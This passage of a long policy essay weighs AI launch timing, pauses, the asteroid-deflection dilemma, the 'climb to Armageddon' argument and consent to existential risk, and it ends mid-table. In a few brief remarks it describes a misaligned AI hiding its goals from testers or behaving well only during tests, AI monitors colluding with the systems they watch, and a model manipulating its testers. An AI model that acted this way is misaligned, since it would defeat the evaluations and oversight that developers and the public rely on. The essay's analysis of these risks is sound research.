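The best wait is short when safety work is very fast, because it is soon finished, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. If safety work cut the risk by 1% a year, for example, 14 years of it would lower a 50% risk only to 43%, and about 30% of the people alive at the start would have died by then. The best wait is longest when safety work moves at a moderate pace or the starting risk is extremely high.

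Bostrom then changes how he values years of life. He first discounts future years by 3% a year, then supposes that life after a success is twice as good, and finally adds diminishing marginal utility. For a starting risk of 50%, the best delay changes as follows.

| Assumptions, each added to the ones above | Safety work cuts risk by 10% a year | Safety work cuts risk by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
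| All years of life count equally | 9.4 years | None |
| 3% discount | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life after success is twice as good | 6.7 years | None |
| Diminishing marginal utility | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting matters so much because most of the promised years are centuries away. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years and an ordinary remaining life about 18, so the break-even risk falls from 97% to 44%. Bostrom concludes that such changes do not overturn his basic result. His conclusion is fair if safety work makes decent progress. If progress is slow, the best choice varies between launching at once and waiting 29 years, depending on how people value future years of life.

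Häggström was appalled that Bostrom's paper sometimes favours an immediate launch at a 95% risk of doom. That result assumes that safety work makes no progress and does not discount future years. Applying the 3% discount to the same case changes the recommendation to never launching. Häggström's broader complaint is harder to answer. He argues that most people care about more than their own well-being, and that a calculation limited to existing people leaves out his own concern for future generations.

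Even mild concern for future generations greatly lengthens the wait before launch. One reader reran Bostrom's simple model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of extinction at launch fell from about 19% to 6%. Every wait in Bostrom's basic table rose to at least four years.

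Another reader applied the same reasoning to earlier generations. If medieval alchemists had offered their contemporaries a 3% chance of living 1,400 years and a 97% chance that everyone would die, accepting would have raised average life expectancy slightly. But if everyone had died, nobody now alive would have been born. The example shows how much could be lost under a policy based only on the interests of existing people.

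### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety research may speed up once there is a finished system to study. Until then, researchers work on weaker models and hope that their methods will carry over. Once the system exists, they can run it in a restricted environment, look for failures and use its abilities to help with the research. Bostrom expects this to bring rapid progress at first, followed by diminishing returns.

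In one of his scenarios, AGI already exists. Safety work cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about the first four months, then 25% a year for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. If the risk starts at 50%, it falls to about 35% in the first four months and to 26% a year later. The best time to launch is after those 1.3 years, because the risk then falls too slowly to justify the deaths during a longer wait. If the risk starts at 80% or more, the best wait is 6.3 years.

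Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They should move quickly towards AGI, then pause before they scale it up or release it widely, because extra time improves safety most at that point. In another scenario, AGI is five years away and safety work cuts the risk by only 5% a year until it arrives. If the risk starts at 50%, the best plan would be to reach AGI immediately, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years.

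This plan depends on the pause. On the same figures, developers who hurry to AGI and then pause launch at a risk of 26%. If they fail to pause, the risk is 50%, which is higher than the 39% they would have faced by taking the full five years and not pausing. Hurrying also leaves governments less time to prepare to enforce a pause. People who quote the first half of the phrase should therefore explain who will make developers pause once they reach AGI.

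The length of the pause can depend on safety tests. In another model, Bostrom supposes that nobody knows the true risk when AGI arrives, and that seven levels from 1% to 99% are equally likely. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and they use the results to decide whether to launch or keep waiting. In the scenario where AGI already exists, the average wait is 1.4 years if the true risk started at 1% and 8.9 years if it started at 99%. Without tests, the best choice would be to wait 3.9 years whatever the true risk.

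Testing can lower or raise the risk at launch. In that scenario it lowers the average risk from 22.9% to 20.6%, but in a similar one with faster late progress it shortens the average wait by two years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Bostrom stresses that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results. Tests must also measure the right thing, and Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its goals or its intelligence from the people studying it. A system that behaved well only during tests would pass them, and developers would launch early when they should wait longest.

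### Learning before an irreversible step

Economists have studied a related problem, how fast to adopt a technology whose harms are still unknown. If people cannot undo the decision, waiting can be the best choice even when adopting now is better than never adopting. Suppose a new technology would earn an industry $1 million a year for two years if it is safe, which has a 90% chance. If it is harmful, an industry that has already adopted it loses $10 million and cannot go back. Everyone will know which it is after a year. In millions of dollars, the expected values are

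- adopting now: (0.9 × 2) − (0.1 × 10) = 0.8
- waiting a year, then adopting if it is safe: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9
- never adopting: 0.

Someone who compared only the first and last options would adopt now and miss the best one.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, developed a model of this kind for an economy with many sectors. Society learns about the risks of misuse over time, so the best course is to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. They found that if the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster growth is a reason to adopt more slowly, contrary to the usual claim that a very powerful technology is too valuable to delay. Unregulated firms adopt inefficiently because they do not bear all the damage.

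Their result depends on people learning while they wait. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) summarises research which found that faster adoption is generally better when people learn mainly by using a technology. People can learn about AI in both ways. They discover some faults only by using it, and they can find these in weaker systems whose failures they survive. They could not learn from a superintelligence that killed everyone, so the argument for learning by use becomes weaker as the possible harm increases.

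Developers also don't know how much a year of research will improve safety. Gan (2026) treats this as the central unknown in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. His example uses judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which supposes that AI could go from automating software engineering to beating top experts at nearly everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe if development runs at full speed. In the example, a regulator wants to keep the danger near 1% a month without delaying any advance by more than a year. To meet that limit, safety research must halve the danger almost six times. This would take about 17 months at the estimated rate of progress if every chip were used for safety research.

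Gan proposes an early pause, in which a laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research and then starts its original development schedule late. Computing power grows so quickly in the model that a laboratory starting a year late needs only an eighth of its chips, instead of half, to follow that schedule, and can use many of the rest for safety. In one version of the plan, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, while customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services. These figures rest on forecasters' judgements rather than measurements, but they show that a year's delay could matter a great deal if laboratories spent it on safety.

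Gan and Bostrom disagree about when to pause because Bostrom emphasises that late research may be more productive, while Gan emphasises that early research protects people during every later stage of development. Gan also counts the danger from AI systems already in use, which continues during a pause. Slowing down prolongs that danger by spreading the same advances over more months, and it makes each advance safer only if researchers use the extra time well. A pause in which companies just sell more of their existing AI is therefore much less valuable than one in which they move their chips to safety research.

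### How a pause could do harm

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. A pause might come too early, so that people think it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. Rules might add paperwork without improving safety. Work could move to less scrupulous developers, or into military projects if governments exempted national security. Countries might cheat on an agreement or accuse one another of cheating, and enforcing it might require a dangerous amount of surveillance and control. A temporary halt could become permanent, so that nobody received the benefits.

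If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI may advance explosively once the pause ends, and people will have had less time to get used to weaker systems. McAleese adds that cheaper hardware would let more groups build superintelligence, including some too small to employ a safety team. He proposes slowing hardware progress as well, but concedes that chip makers have strong reasons to resist.

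These harms depend on the kind of pause. Bostrom is most comfortable with a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. It is also likely to be short. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models pauses, assumes that a rival six months behind would catch up after 12 months. A government moratorium or an international ban could last longer, but would bring more of the dangers on Bostrom's list.

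One critic replied that many of the items describe a failed pause. A successful one, the critic argued, would also cover hardware and algorithms, and would end when there was broad agreement that it was safe to continue. This is a good answer to anyone who treats the list as an argument for speeding up. It helps campaigners less, because they cannot be sure of getting the pause they asked for.

### What the models leave out

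All these calculations assume that one careful planner can set the launch date. Bostrom acknowledges that nobody has such control over AGI. Several companies and governments are developing AI, and a developer that waits for the risk to fall to 20% gains little safety if a competitor launches while it is still 50%.

A planner would also need to know the risk and how fast it was falling. In the basic models, the risk falls smoothly on a known schedule. Actual progress on safety depends on what researchers discover and how much money and computing power they get, and it could stop or reverse as systems become more capable.

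The models also give every catastrophe the same value, usually zero. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* argues that the case for delaying AI is quite different from that for stopping an asteroid, because a large enough asteroid would rule out any future civilisation. Machines that replaced humanity might build a civilisation of their own. Whether that civilisation would have any value is a moral question that calculating the best launch date cannot settle. Whatever the answer, the loss to the people the machines killed would be the same.

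No single person can choose the launch date, but many people can affect how fast the risk falls. Governments can fund safety research, and companies can give it more of their chips. In the example with a 50% starting risk and one death in 40 each year, raising the rate of safety progress from 10% to 20% a year lowers the risk at the best launch date from 20% to 11% and moves that date more than a year and a half earlier.

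## Checking whether the protection is itself dangerous

Faster safety work is worth having only if it does not create a new danger. Carl Sagan illustrated this risk with the story of Camarina, an ancient Greek city in Sicily whose people drained a marsh to improve their health. The marsh had also protected them from their enemies, who wiped them out once it was gone. Skeptic recounts that Sagan told the story in Parade magazine and in his 1994 book *Pale Blue Dot* to warn about nuclear defences against asteroids.

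People could also use an asteroid defence to cause an impact, which might make the defence more dangerous than the asteroids. Sagan called this the deflection dilemma and made the idea famous, but *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, a Founders Pledge report for philanthropists, traces it to the American aerospace writer Dandridge Cole. Cole raised it in the early 1960s and described it in *Islands in Space* (1964), a book he wrote with Donald Cox.

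### How often large asteroids strike

*Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions* (Sagan and Ostro, 1994) estimates how often objects of different sizes hit Earth.

| Width of the object | Average time between impacts | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| A few tens of metres | 1,000 years | An explosion as large as that of the most powerful nuclear weapon ever detonated |
| 200 metres | 10,000 years | Possible effects on the global climate |
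| About 1.5 kilometres | 500,000 years | The end of agriculture and probably more than a billion deaths |
| 2.5 kilometres | 1 million years | The death of a significant fraction of humanity |

Objects as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs are much rarer. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord puts the chance that an asteroid more than 10 kilometres wide hits Earth in an average century at one in 1.5 million.

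Even the smaller catastrophes cause relatively few deaths a year when averaged over time. Sagan and Ostro averaged 1.5 billion deaths over 500,000 years and got 3,000 a year, when smoking was killing about three million people a year. They accepted that the end of civilisation differs in kind from many separate deaths. But they wrote that anyone who makes that point should also consider other improbable disasters of the same kind, such as a new pandemic, and ask whether asteroids are the most dangerous.

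### How a defence could become a weapon

The best-known plan at the time was to explode nuclear weapons just above an asteroid's surface. A single large blast could change the asteroid's speed by more than about one metre per second, which might break it apart. Sagan and Ostro thought the only prudent method was to "herd" it with several smaller explosions, measuring its orbit after each one.

Someone with this equipment could also push an asteroid that was going to miss Earth into hitting it. Sagan and Ostro thought this would be harder than deflection, but not by orders of magnitude. With two colleagues, they calculated that explosions totalling about 60 megatons could make an asteroid called 1991 OA hit Earth in 2070. They feared that another Hitler or Stalin, or a religious fanatic, might gain control of such a system, or that technicians might make a mistake with it. They also doubted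 that the United Nations could keep control of it, or that sharing it among many countries would deter all of them from using it.

They advised waiting, because astronomers would probably discover a dangerous asteroid many decades before it arrived, leaving time to build a defence with cheaper and safer technology. They put the odds against needing one in the 21st century at 5,000 to 1. Building it early would therefore add almost nothing to people's safety, but would expose them to the risk of its misuse throughout that time. Sagan and Ostro warned in a shorter article, *Dangers of asteroid deflection* (1994), that this could introduce "a new category of danger" far greater than the asteroids.

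### When a deflection system makes people safer

Even a deflection system that prevented every natural impact would make people safer only if the chance of someone causing an impact with it, through malice or error, were smaller than the chance of a natural one. Ord puts the chance of a natural impact that could end humanity at about one in a million per century. The builders would need to be confident that the chance of someone causing such an impact would be lower than that over a century of wars, coups and accidents, and no existing record of human behaviour could justify that confidence.

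In a technical paper with Alan Harris and Gregory Canavan, Sagan and Ostro estimated that a system able to change an asteroid's speed by one metre per second would offer about 100 chances of misuse for each proper use. Simple geometry gives a similar figure. To hit Earth naturally, an asteroid must pass through a disc about 6,400 kilometres in radius. A push of one metre per second moves it about 63,000 kilometres in two years, if one ignores gravity. An attacker with two years could therefore use any asteroid due to pass through a disc nearly ten times as wide. That disc has about 100 times the area, so about 100 asteroids pass through it for every one that would have hit Earth.

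If there are 100 opportunities for misuse for each natural impact, the system makes people safer only if the probability of someone successfully using any given one is below 1%. This is a much easier standard to meet than one in a million. Very large asteroids are so rare that an attacker would seldom find one within reach. Even if someone used every opportunity, the chance of an extinction-level impact would be 100 times one in a million, or one in 10,000 per century.

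A patient attacker would have more to choose from, because the number of usable asteroids grows with the square of the distance the attacker can move them. Sagan and Ostro wrote that, of the hundred or so kilometre-sized asteroids then known, only about one a century would come close enough to steer into Earth. If astronomers found all 2,000 or so, about 20 a century would. The natural risk is one in 5,000 per century, so there would be 100,000 chances of misuse for each proper use, and the tolerable probability of misuse would fall to 0.001% per chance. But the attacker would have to move an asteroid about two million kilometres, which would take decades at one metre per second. The danger depends heavily on whether anyone could work for that long without being noticed.

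These attacks would use asteroids about a kilometre wide, which could kill a billion people but probably not everyone. An asteroid ten times as wide has about 1,000 times the mass, so it would need a correspondingly larger push.

Astronomers have since reduced the benefit of building a deflection system early. According to Ord, they had found about 95% of the asteroids between one and ten kilometres wide by 2020, and more than 99% of the larger ones. None of these was on course to hit Earth. This lowers the chance of an impact in the next hundred years from a long-run average of one in 6,000 to one in 120,000 for the smaller group, and from one in 1.5 million to less than one in 150 million for the larger. A deflection system would now prevent much less harm than the long-run averages suggest, but it would be just as open to misuse.

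### Why asteroids make poor weapons

Founders Pledge thinks Sagan overestimated the chance of misuse, because few people would want such a weapon. An asteroid could take months or years to arrive, and by then the war might be over. Even at 240,000 miles per hour, it would need more than 24 days to cover the average distance from Mars to Earth. The attacker could use it only once, could not spare friendly countries, and would struggle to hide it. Nuclear powers already have faster and more accurate weapons, and a group that wanted to kill everyone would find biological weapons much cheaper. These arguments led the careers organisation 80,000 Hours to revise a page in December 2024 that had said deliberate deflection could be the greatest threat to Earth from space this century.

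Aiming an asteroid at Earth is also harder than deflecting one, because an attacker has to hit Earth, and perhaps one particular country, while a defender only has to make the asteroid miss. Founders Pledge adds that defenders could push an approaching asteroid away again. But they would need a system ready or enough time to build one. If several countries kept systems ready in case another attacked, they would be relying on the balance of power that Sagan and Ostro considered unrealistic.

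Defenders would also have to notice the attack. Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits?* points out that surveys look for new asteroids and do not routinely check whether the roughly 30,000 already in the catalogue have changed course. Sagan and Ostro worried that an attacker might hide nuclear explosions behind the asteroid. Regular checks of large asteroids would make such an attack much harder to hide, because they would reveal the changed orbit even if nobody saw the blasts.

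The argument that asteroids are useless to armies is less reassuring when leaders are irrational. Founders Pledge concedes that large military bureaucracies sometimes pursue weapons of doubtful use, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons, and that groups such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo have come close to wanting everyone dead. It argues more convincingly that such people have easier ways to kill.

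Ord thinks a self-inflicted impact is extremely unlikely but may still be a bigger risk than a natural one. One reason he thinks it unlikely is that several deflection methods, including nuclear explosions, can knock an asteroid off course but are too crude to aim it at a chosen country. He suggests these may be the best methods to develop. Their imprecision should discourage a government that wants to destroy one enemy, but not someone who is content to hit Earth anywhere. An attacker could also gain some of the control Ord hopes they would lack by steering the asteroid with repeated blasts and measuring its orbit after each one.

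Accidents are a separate problem. Nautilus notes that a failed deflection could move the point of impact from one country to another, which might start a war. Mining companies may one day move asteroids to make them cheaper to exploit, and they will make more mistakes as they move more of them. Founders Pledge also expects the danger of misuse to grow if people settle other planets, since a colony on Mars could attack Earth without harming its own climate. Misuse is unlikely now partly because nobody yet has much ability or reason to move asteroids.

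### What DART and Hera have shown

NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) was the first real test of deflection. On 26 September 2022, it crashed a spacecraft of about 600 kilograms into Dimorphos, an asteroid that orbits a larger one called Didymos. Neither asteroid threatened Earth. The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit of 11 hours and 55 minutes by about 32 minutes. NASA chose a pair of asteroids so that it could measure the change precisely without risking a change in the pair's path around the Sun.

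The test showed that people can deliberately change an asteroid's motion without nuclear weapons, but the push was very small. Dimorphos's speed changed by about 2.7 millimetres per second, less than a three-hundredth of the one metre per second in Sagan and Ostro's calculation. At that rate an asteroid drifts about 85 kilometres off course in a year. Dimorphos is 151 metres wide, and an asteroid a kilometre wide has nearly 300 times its volume. DART is therefore far less powerful than the system Sagan and Ostro feared, and far too weak to deflect a large asteroid at short notice.

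It was also hard to predict. ESA notes that Dimorphos moved much more than earlier simulations had forecast. To find out why, ESA launched a second spacecraft, Hera, in October 2024, and it reached Dimorphos in November 2026. Its first images, in ESA's *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact* (2026), surprised the mission's scientists, who had debated whether DART had left a crater, reshaped the asteroid or left it much the same. Greenwood's *First Images Reveal Results of NASA’s Asteroid-Smashing Mission* (2026) reports that Patrick Michel, who leads the investigation, said the answer was all three. The side DART struck is now flat, and BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *A crater as big as a stadium has been spotted* (2026) adds that the asteroid is tumbling among a swarm of boulders.

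ESA wants to make this deflection method reliable enough for a real emergency. A large error may not matter when the only aim is to miss Earth, but it would ruin an attempt to steer an asteroid into Earth. More accurate predictions would therefore make deflection safer but remove one obstacle to misuse. For now, the benefit seems greater than the risk, since an attacker would still need a much stronger push, a suitable asteroid and years of further corrections.

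### Detection before power

Sagan and Ostro supported Spaceguard, a $300 million proposal to use six telescopes to find more than 95% of the asteroids at least one kilometre wide within 30 years. They opposed building the means to move asteroids before anyone had found one that needed moving. More generally, their advice suggests that people should locate a danger before building anything powerful enough to cause it.

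Detection carries some risk. A complete catalogue would help an attacker find a suitable asteroid, but only an attacker who could move one. Sagan and Ostro also feared that news of thousands of near misses would frighten the public into demanding an unnecessary deflection system. They hoped that accurate orbits and honest explanations would prevent this, and the scare over asteroid 2024 YR4 did end when better measurements arrived.

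The rule works only if detection gives enough warning. Long-period comets come from beyond the outermost planet and may be only months away when astronomers discover them, too late to start building a defence. Sagan and Ostro thought that comets might account for up to a quarter of the impact danger. They still preferred to accept this small natural risk, because they thought a defence able to stop comets would be extremely expensive and even more dangerous to possess.

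### Does the rule work for AI?

For AI, the closest equivalent to an asteroid survey is research into what systems can do and how they fail. Testers can measure how well a model hacks, for example, and companies can report accidents. The closest equivalent to a deflection system is a more powerful AI built for protection, perhaps against other AI systems. As in the asteroid case, the protection could itself do harm, since a model that could find and disable a dangerous AI system might also disable a hospital.

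Detection is much harder to separate from power in AI research. The researcher Dan Hendrycks has warned that "safety and general capabilities are hard to disentangle", though not in every case. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something its developers did not want, but also makes it more useful to customers and criminals. To find out whether a model could help design a weapon, testers have to draw out that ability as fully as they can. Nielsen similarly objects that much alignment work speeds up dangerous progress.

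People also lose more by going without powerful AI than by leaving asteroids alone. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) discusses the "safety tax", the performance that developers give up when they make a system safer. Building only AI as weak as that of 2010 would prevent a catastrophe, but developers would lose so much performance that many would refuse. The rule also assumes that a warning will come in time, which Irving doubts. If he is right, AI is less like an asteroid than a comet, which can appear with little warning.

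But the deflection dilemma is severe mainly because natural impacts are so rare. If the danger is one in a million, almost any risk from the protection will outweigh it. The median AI researcher's estimate of the chance of catastrophe is much higher, at 5%. Suppose a programme of safety research would halve that to 2.5% but add one percentage point by making AI more capable. The total would be 3.5%, so the research would be worthwhile. If it added three points, the total would be 5.5%, and people would be safer without it. A critic of safety research therefore has to show that it adds more danger than it removes, not just that it is dual-use.

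Some measures avoid most of this difficulty because they add little to what AI can do. Governments can track the chips used to train large models, companies can protect their systems from theft, and testers can study models that already exist. It is sensible to start with these, for the same reason Sagan and Ostro started with telescopes. These measures may not be enough, because someone who discovers that a model is dangerous still has to stop it or make it safe.

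### The climber who is bound to fall

A protective measure might do harm even if it works as intended and nobody misuses it. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall. A fall now may break a few bones, but a fall from higher up may kill her, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

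Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. **Certain failure.** A safety failure will happen sooner or later. By a failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. **Getting worse.** The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the result to be.
3. **Comparison.** People should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if they provide safety measures than if they do not.
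4. **Common decency.** People should not do something if they expect it to make things go worse.

If all four premises are true, people should not try to make AI safer. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle because the premises seem reasonable but the conclusion is highly implausible, and they ask which premise to reject. They do not object to safety in general, since sterilising a surgeon's instruments, for example, does not help the instruments become more dangerous.

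The argument can hold even if failure is not certain. Suppose that without a safeguard, AI will fail in two years and kill 20,000 people. With the safeguard, it will either never fail or fail in six years, when it is much stronger, and kill two million. If *s* is the probability that it never fails, the expected number of deaths with the safeguard is (1 − *s*) × 2 million, which is below 20,000 only if *s* is greater than 99%. If the later disaster would kill only 40,000, *s* needs to be greater than 50%. The argument is therefore strongest when the possible damage grows quickly.

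### Ways out of the argument

Cappelen and colleagues call one group of possible replies "optimism". An optimist rejects the premise that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment. They add that each step towards near-perfect safety is harder than the last, whereas causing damage takes no precision. AI could help build better safeguards, but even if its power to protect usually matched its power to harm, a brief lapse could be disastrous.

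Their answer shows that perfect safety is unlikely, which doesn't make failure certain. If the chance of a disaster is 10% in the first year and halves every year after that, people are never perfectly safe, yet the chance that a disaster ever happens is only about 19%. But if the annual chance stops falling at 1%, a disaster becomes almost certain in the long run. The dispute is therefore about whether there is a limit to how reliable safeguards can become.

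Combining several safeguards may help. If three safeguards each fail a tenth of the time, for unrelated reasons, all three will fail together one time in a thousand. If they share the same weakness, they could all fail together a tenth of the time. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* examines seven weaknesses that different safety techniques might share. One is that AI systems that monitor other systems might collude with them.

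Another group of replies, "mitigation", proposes limiting the damage when AI fails, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues respond that great harm is difficult to contain and sometimes impossible to undo. They also think mitigation could postpone some failures until AI is more powerful. But they accept that handles fixed to the rock might be a good idea, because handles would make a fall less likely and give a falling climber something to grab. A reliable way to shut down an AI system early in a failure would be similar.

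The remaining replies, which they call "holism", concern what happens after the first disaster. A climber with broken bones will probably stop climbing, but companies may continue building AI after an accident. Suppose that in the earlier example, companies carry on after the first 20,000 deaths and later cause a disaster that kills two million, with or without the safeguard. The safeguard then reduces total deaths from 2,020,000 to two million, saving 20,000 lives. The argument against safety works only if an early disaster would make the later one less likely or less severe.

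Cappelen and colleagues make a similar point with a terrorist who plans to attack a village, a town and a city. Someone who can save only the village should do so, even though the first successful attack will then be the larger one on the town. They reply that a final AI disaster is not inevitable, and that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. They also suggest that AI that seems safe will attract more money and bring the final disaster sooner. But they concede that the overall effect is complicated, so their argument falls well short of showing that safety measures do harm.

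Some other versions of holism appeal to AI's benefits. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI could do as much harm as good, and that it is dangerous to gamble on the good outweighing the harm. Others appeal to what people learn from failure. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if safety measures make one climb worse, they will make every climb worse. This doesn't follow if people learn enough from one accident to avoid the next. But learning can also support their conclusion, because people may learn nearly as much from a small accident as from a large one.

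The debate over whether failure is certain has continued in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, where Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne examine four ways humanity might survive. Scientific obstacles might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, people might ban the research, powerful AI might have goals that do not lead it to destroy humanity, or people might detect and disable dangerous systems. One reply, *Defending Alignment*, argues that the third outcome is more plausible than the three philosophers allow. In their answer to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne again stress that AI systems are likely to form goals that conflict with human ones. The more probable any of the four outcomes is, the weaker the first premise of the climbing argument.

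Readers also replied to Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne in an online forum, where one asked whether the paper assumes its conclusion. The objection is fair if failure is certain and a safeguard can only postpone it, but the argument can also work with a weaker premise. Another reader noted that companies seem to be rushing ahead without promising ways to align AI. If so, refusing to work on safety will not slow them down, just as withholding chalk will not stop a climber who is happy to climb without it. This reply answers only part of the argument, because a safeguard could still delay the first failure while AI grows stronger.

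The most useful reply is that many people who worry about AI want to pause or stop its development. Pausing is a safety measure, but it does not help AI become more powerful before it fails. It keeps the climber where she is or brings her down, so the third premise is false for a pause that holds. Cappelen and colleagues list bans on certain kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies that might follow from their argument, and supporters of a pause would call both safety measures.

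## Asking who may accept the risk for everyone

Unlike a climber, who risks only her own life, a company that builds superintelligence risks everyone's. Even if the expected benefits outweighed the danger, the company would still need some right to impose that risk on people who never agreed to it.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines riding in a taxi with two close relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5. The model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but a catastrophe could kill eight billion people instead of four, and nobody knew the odds. The driver had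 at least asked his passengers. OpenAI released GPT-5 without a catastrophe, but exposing people to such a risk without asking them wrongs them even if no harm follows.

Doctors may operate on an unconscious patient without consent if the patient would die before anyone could ask for it. That exception does not cover building superintelligence, because people are awake and there is time to ask them.

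Häggström finds one precedent for risking everyone's life, the first nuclear test in July 1945. Some physicists had wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and thought it very unlikely, but in their report they still called further work "highly desirable". They could not have asked the public without revealing the bomb. AI companies have no such secret to keep, since their leaders discuss the danger openly. In 2023 Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the risk at 10% to 25%.

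### From a veto for everyone to a majority vote

In medicine, informed consent means that doctors explain the risks and each patient may refuse. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson pointed out in 2006 that this rule does not extend easily to large engineering projects. One objector could stop a railway if everyone affected had a veto. Without a veto, people cannot opt out, and Hansson thinks it wrong to call that informed consent.

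Häggström accepts this and asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He thinks companies would need such consent even if superintelligence were safe, because it would transform work and the rest of society. In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, he concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban. He asks for "a solid majority of the world's population", and complains that Bostrom's paper on timing does not mention consent.

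A majority vote still exposes the losing side to a danger it rejected. Democracies often do this, for example when they approve a nuclear power station, but they do not normally let a majority vote to kill a minority for the majority's benefit. Häggström's proposal is easier to defend than that, because those who voted for superintelligence would face the same risk of death as those who voted against it. But it leaves out young children and future generations, who cannot vote. The standard is also very demanding. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous vote in the United States would fall far short of it.

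Voters would also need to know how much risk they were accepting. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in return for continued AI development. His own is 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, the total risk over 35 releases would be about 51% (1 − 0.98^35), far more than the 2% people had agreed to.

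Voters may still be able to consent to a risk when nobody can tell them the true odds, just as a patient can agree to an experimental treatment if the doctor admits that its risks are unknown. Häggström says developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. He doubts that their current tests can show this, partly because testing is itself risky. A model that is dangerously good at manipulating people could manipulate the staff who test it before anyone outside the company can object.

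### Nobody consented to delay either

Delay may cause deaths too. About 62 million people die each year, and if superintelligence could have saved most of them, a ten-year ban would lead to hundreds of millions of deaths. Those people would not have agreed to wait. If governments needed the consent of everyone a policy might kill, they could neither allow superintelligence nor forbid it.

Supporters of delay may answer that disease would kill these people, whereas developers would be responsible for deaths caused by a failed superintelligence. This is only partly convincing, because a government that enforces a ban actively stops other people from producing a cure.

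A better answer is that the risk also falls on people who are not dying. A patient may agree to take a drug that could kill him, but he may not agree on behalf of the whole hospital to release a gas that could cure him and has a 10% chance of killing everyone in the building. The other patients may refuse, even though he will die as a result. But refusing would be callous if the danger to them were one in a billion, so their right to refuse depends on the size of the risk. People disagree about how large that risk is for AI.

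People who expect to die soon could vote for an early launch, so we shouldn't assume that everyone would vote to wait. But the deaths caused by delay are no reason to avoid asking. The objection is stronger against Häggström's word "solid", because if the rule required 60% and only 55% voted to build, a minority would be imposing the delay on everyone else. Häggström could reply that people who wait can vote again the next year, although some will have died by then, while nobody could vote again after a failed launch.

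### Who gains and who bears the risk

Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch. This is uncomfortable for supporters of delay who are young, healthy and well paid, because they lose much less by waiting than a dying woman in a poor country does. Bostrom notes that life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years higher in the richest countries than in the poorest.

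But people may not want what would benefit them. Bostrom accepts that an old person might prefer a later launch for a grandchild's sake, and that others may care about future generations or think AI is more dangerous than he does. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month out of a year of life for excellent health, and the people who made decisions for them underestimated how reluctant they were to lose time. Bostrom uses the study to show that old people value a longer life. It also suggests that they would not see their remaining years as little to lose, and that other people should not guess on their behalf whether they would accept the risk.

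The poor would gain only if the benefits reached them, but a farmer without shares in an AI company would face the same risk of death as its founder. Bostrom says that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, and that participants in a successful launch might gain unusual profits and glory, but he sets these questions aside in his paper.

Unequal gains make the founder a poor judge of the risk for everyone else. If success would make the founder's life twice as good but the farmer's only 5% better, then by the break-even formula the founder should accept a risk of up to 50%, and the farmer less than 5%. An honest founder could impose far too much risk on others just by assuming that they stand to gain as much as he does. Peter Isherwell has the same conflict of interest in *Don't Look Up*, because his technology company would profit from mining the comet.

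### "If we don't, someone else will"

Developers often answer that refusing to build superintelligence would achieve nothing, because a rival would build it anyway. Tegmark told The World that heads of AI companies usually say in private that superintelligence is inevitable, and so dangerous that only they can build it safely.

Häggström describes how this belief increased the number of competitors. DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. Distrust of DeepMind helped lead to OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI then led to Anthropic and xAI. Each new company hoped to be a safer winner than the existing competitors.

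A small example shows why developers may race even if they would all rather everyone stopped than everyone raced. Suppose two developers each value ordinary life at 100, being first to superintelligence at an extra 20, and a catastrophe at zero. If one races alone, the risk of catastrophe is 10%. If both race, they take less care and the risk rises to 15%, with each equally likely to win. One developer's expected values are as follows.

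| | The rival stops | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This developer stops | 100 | 90 |
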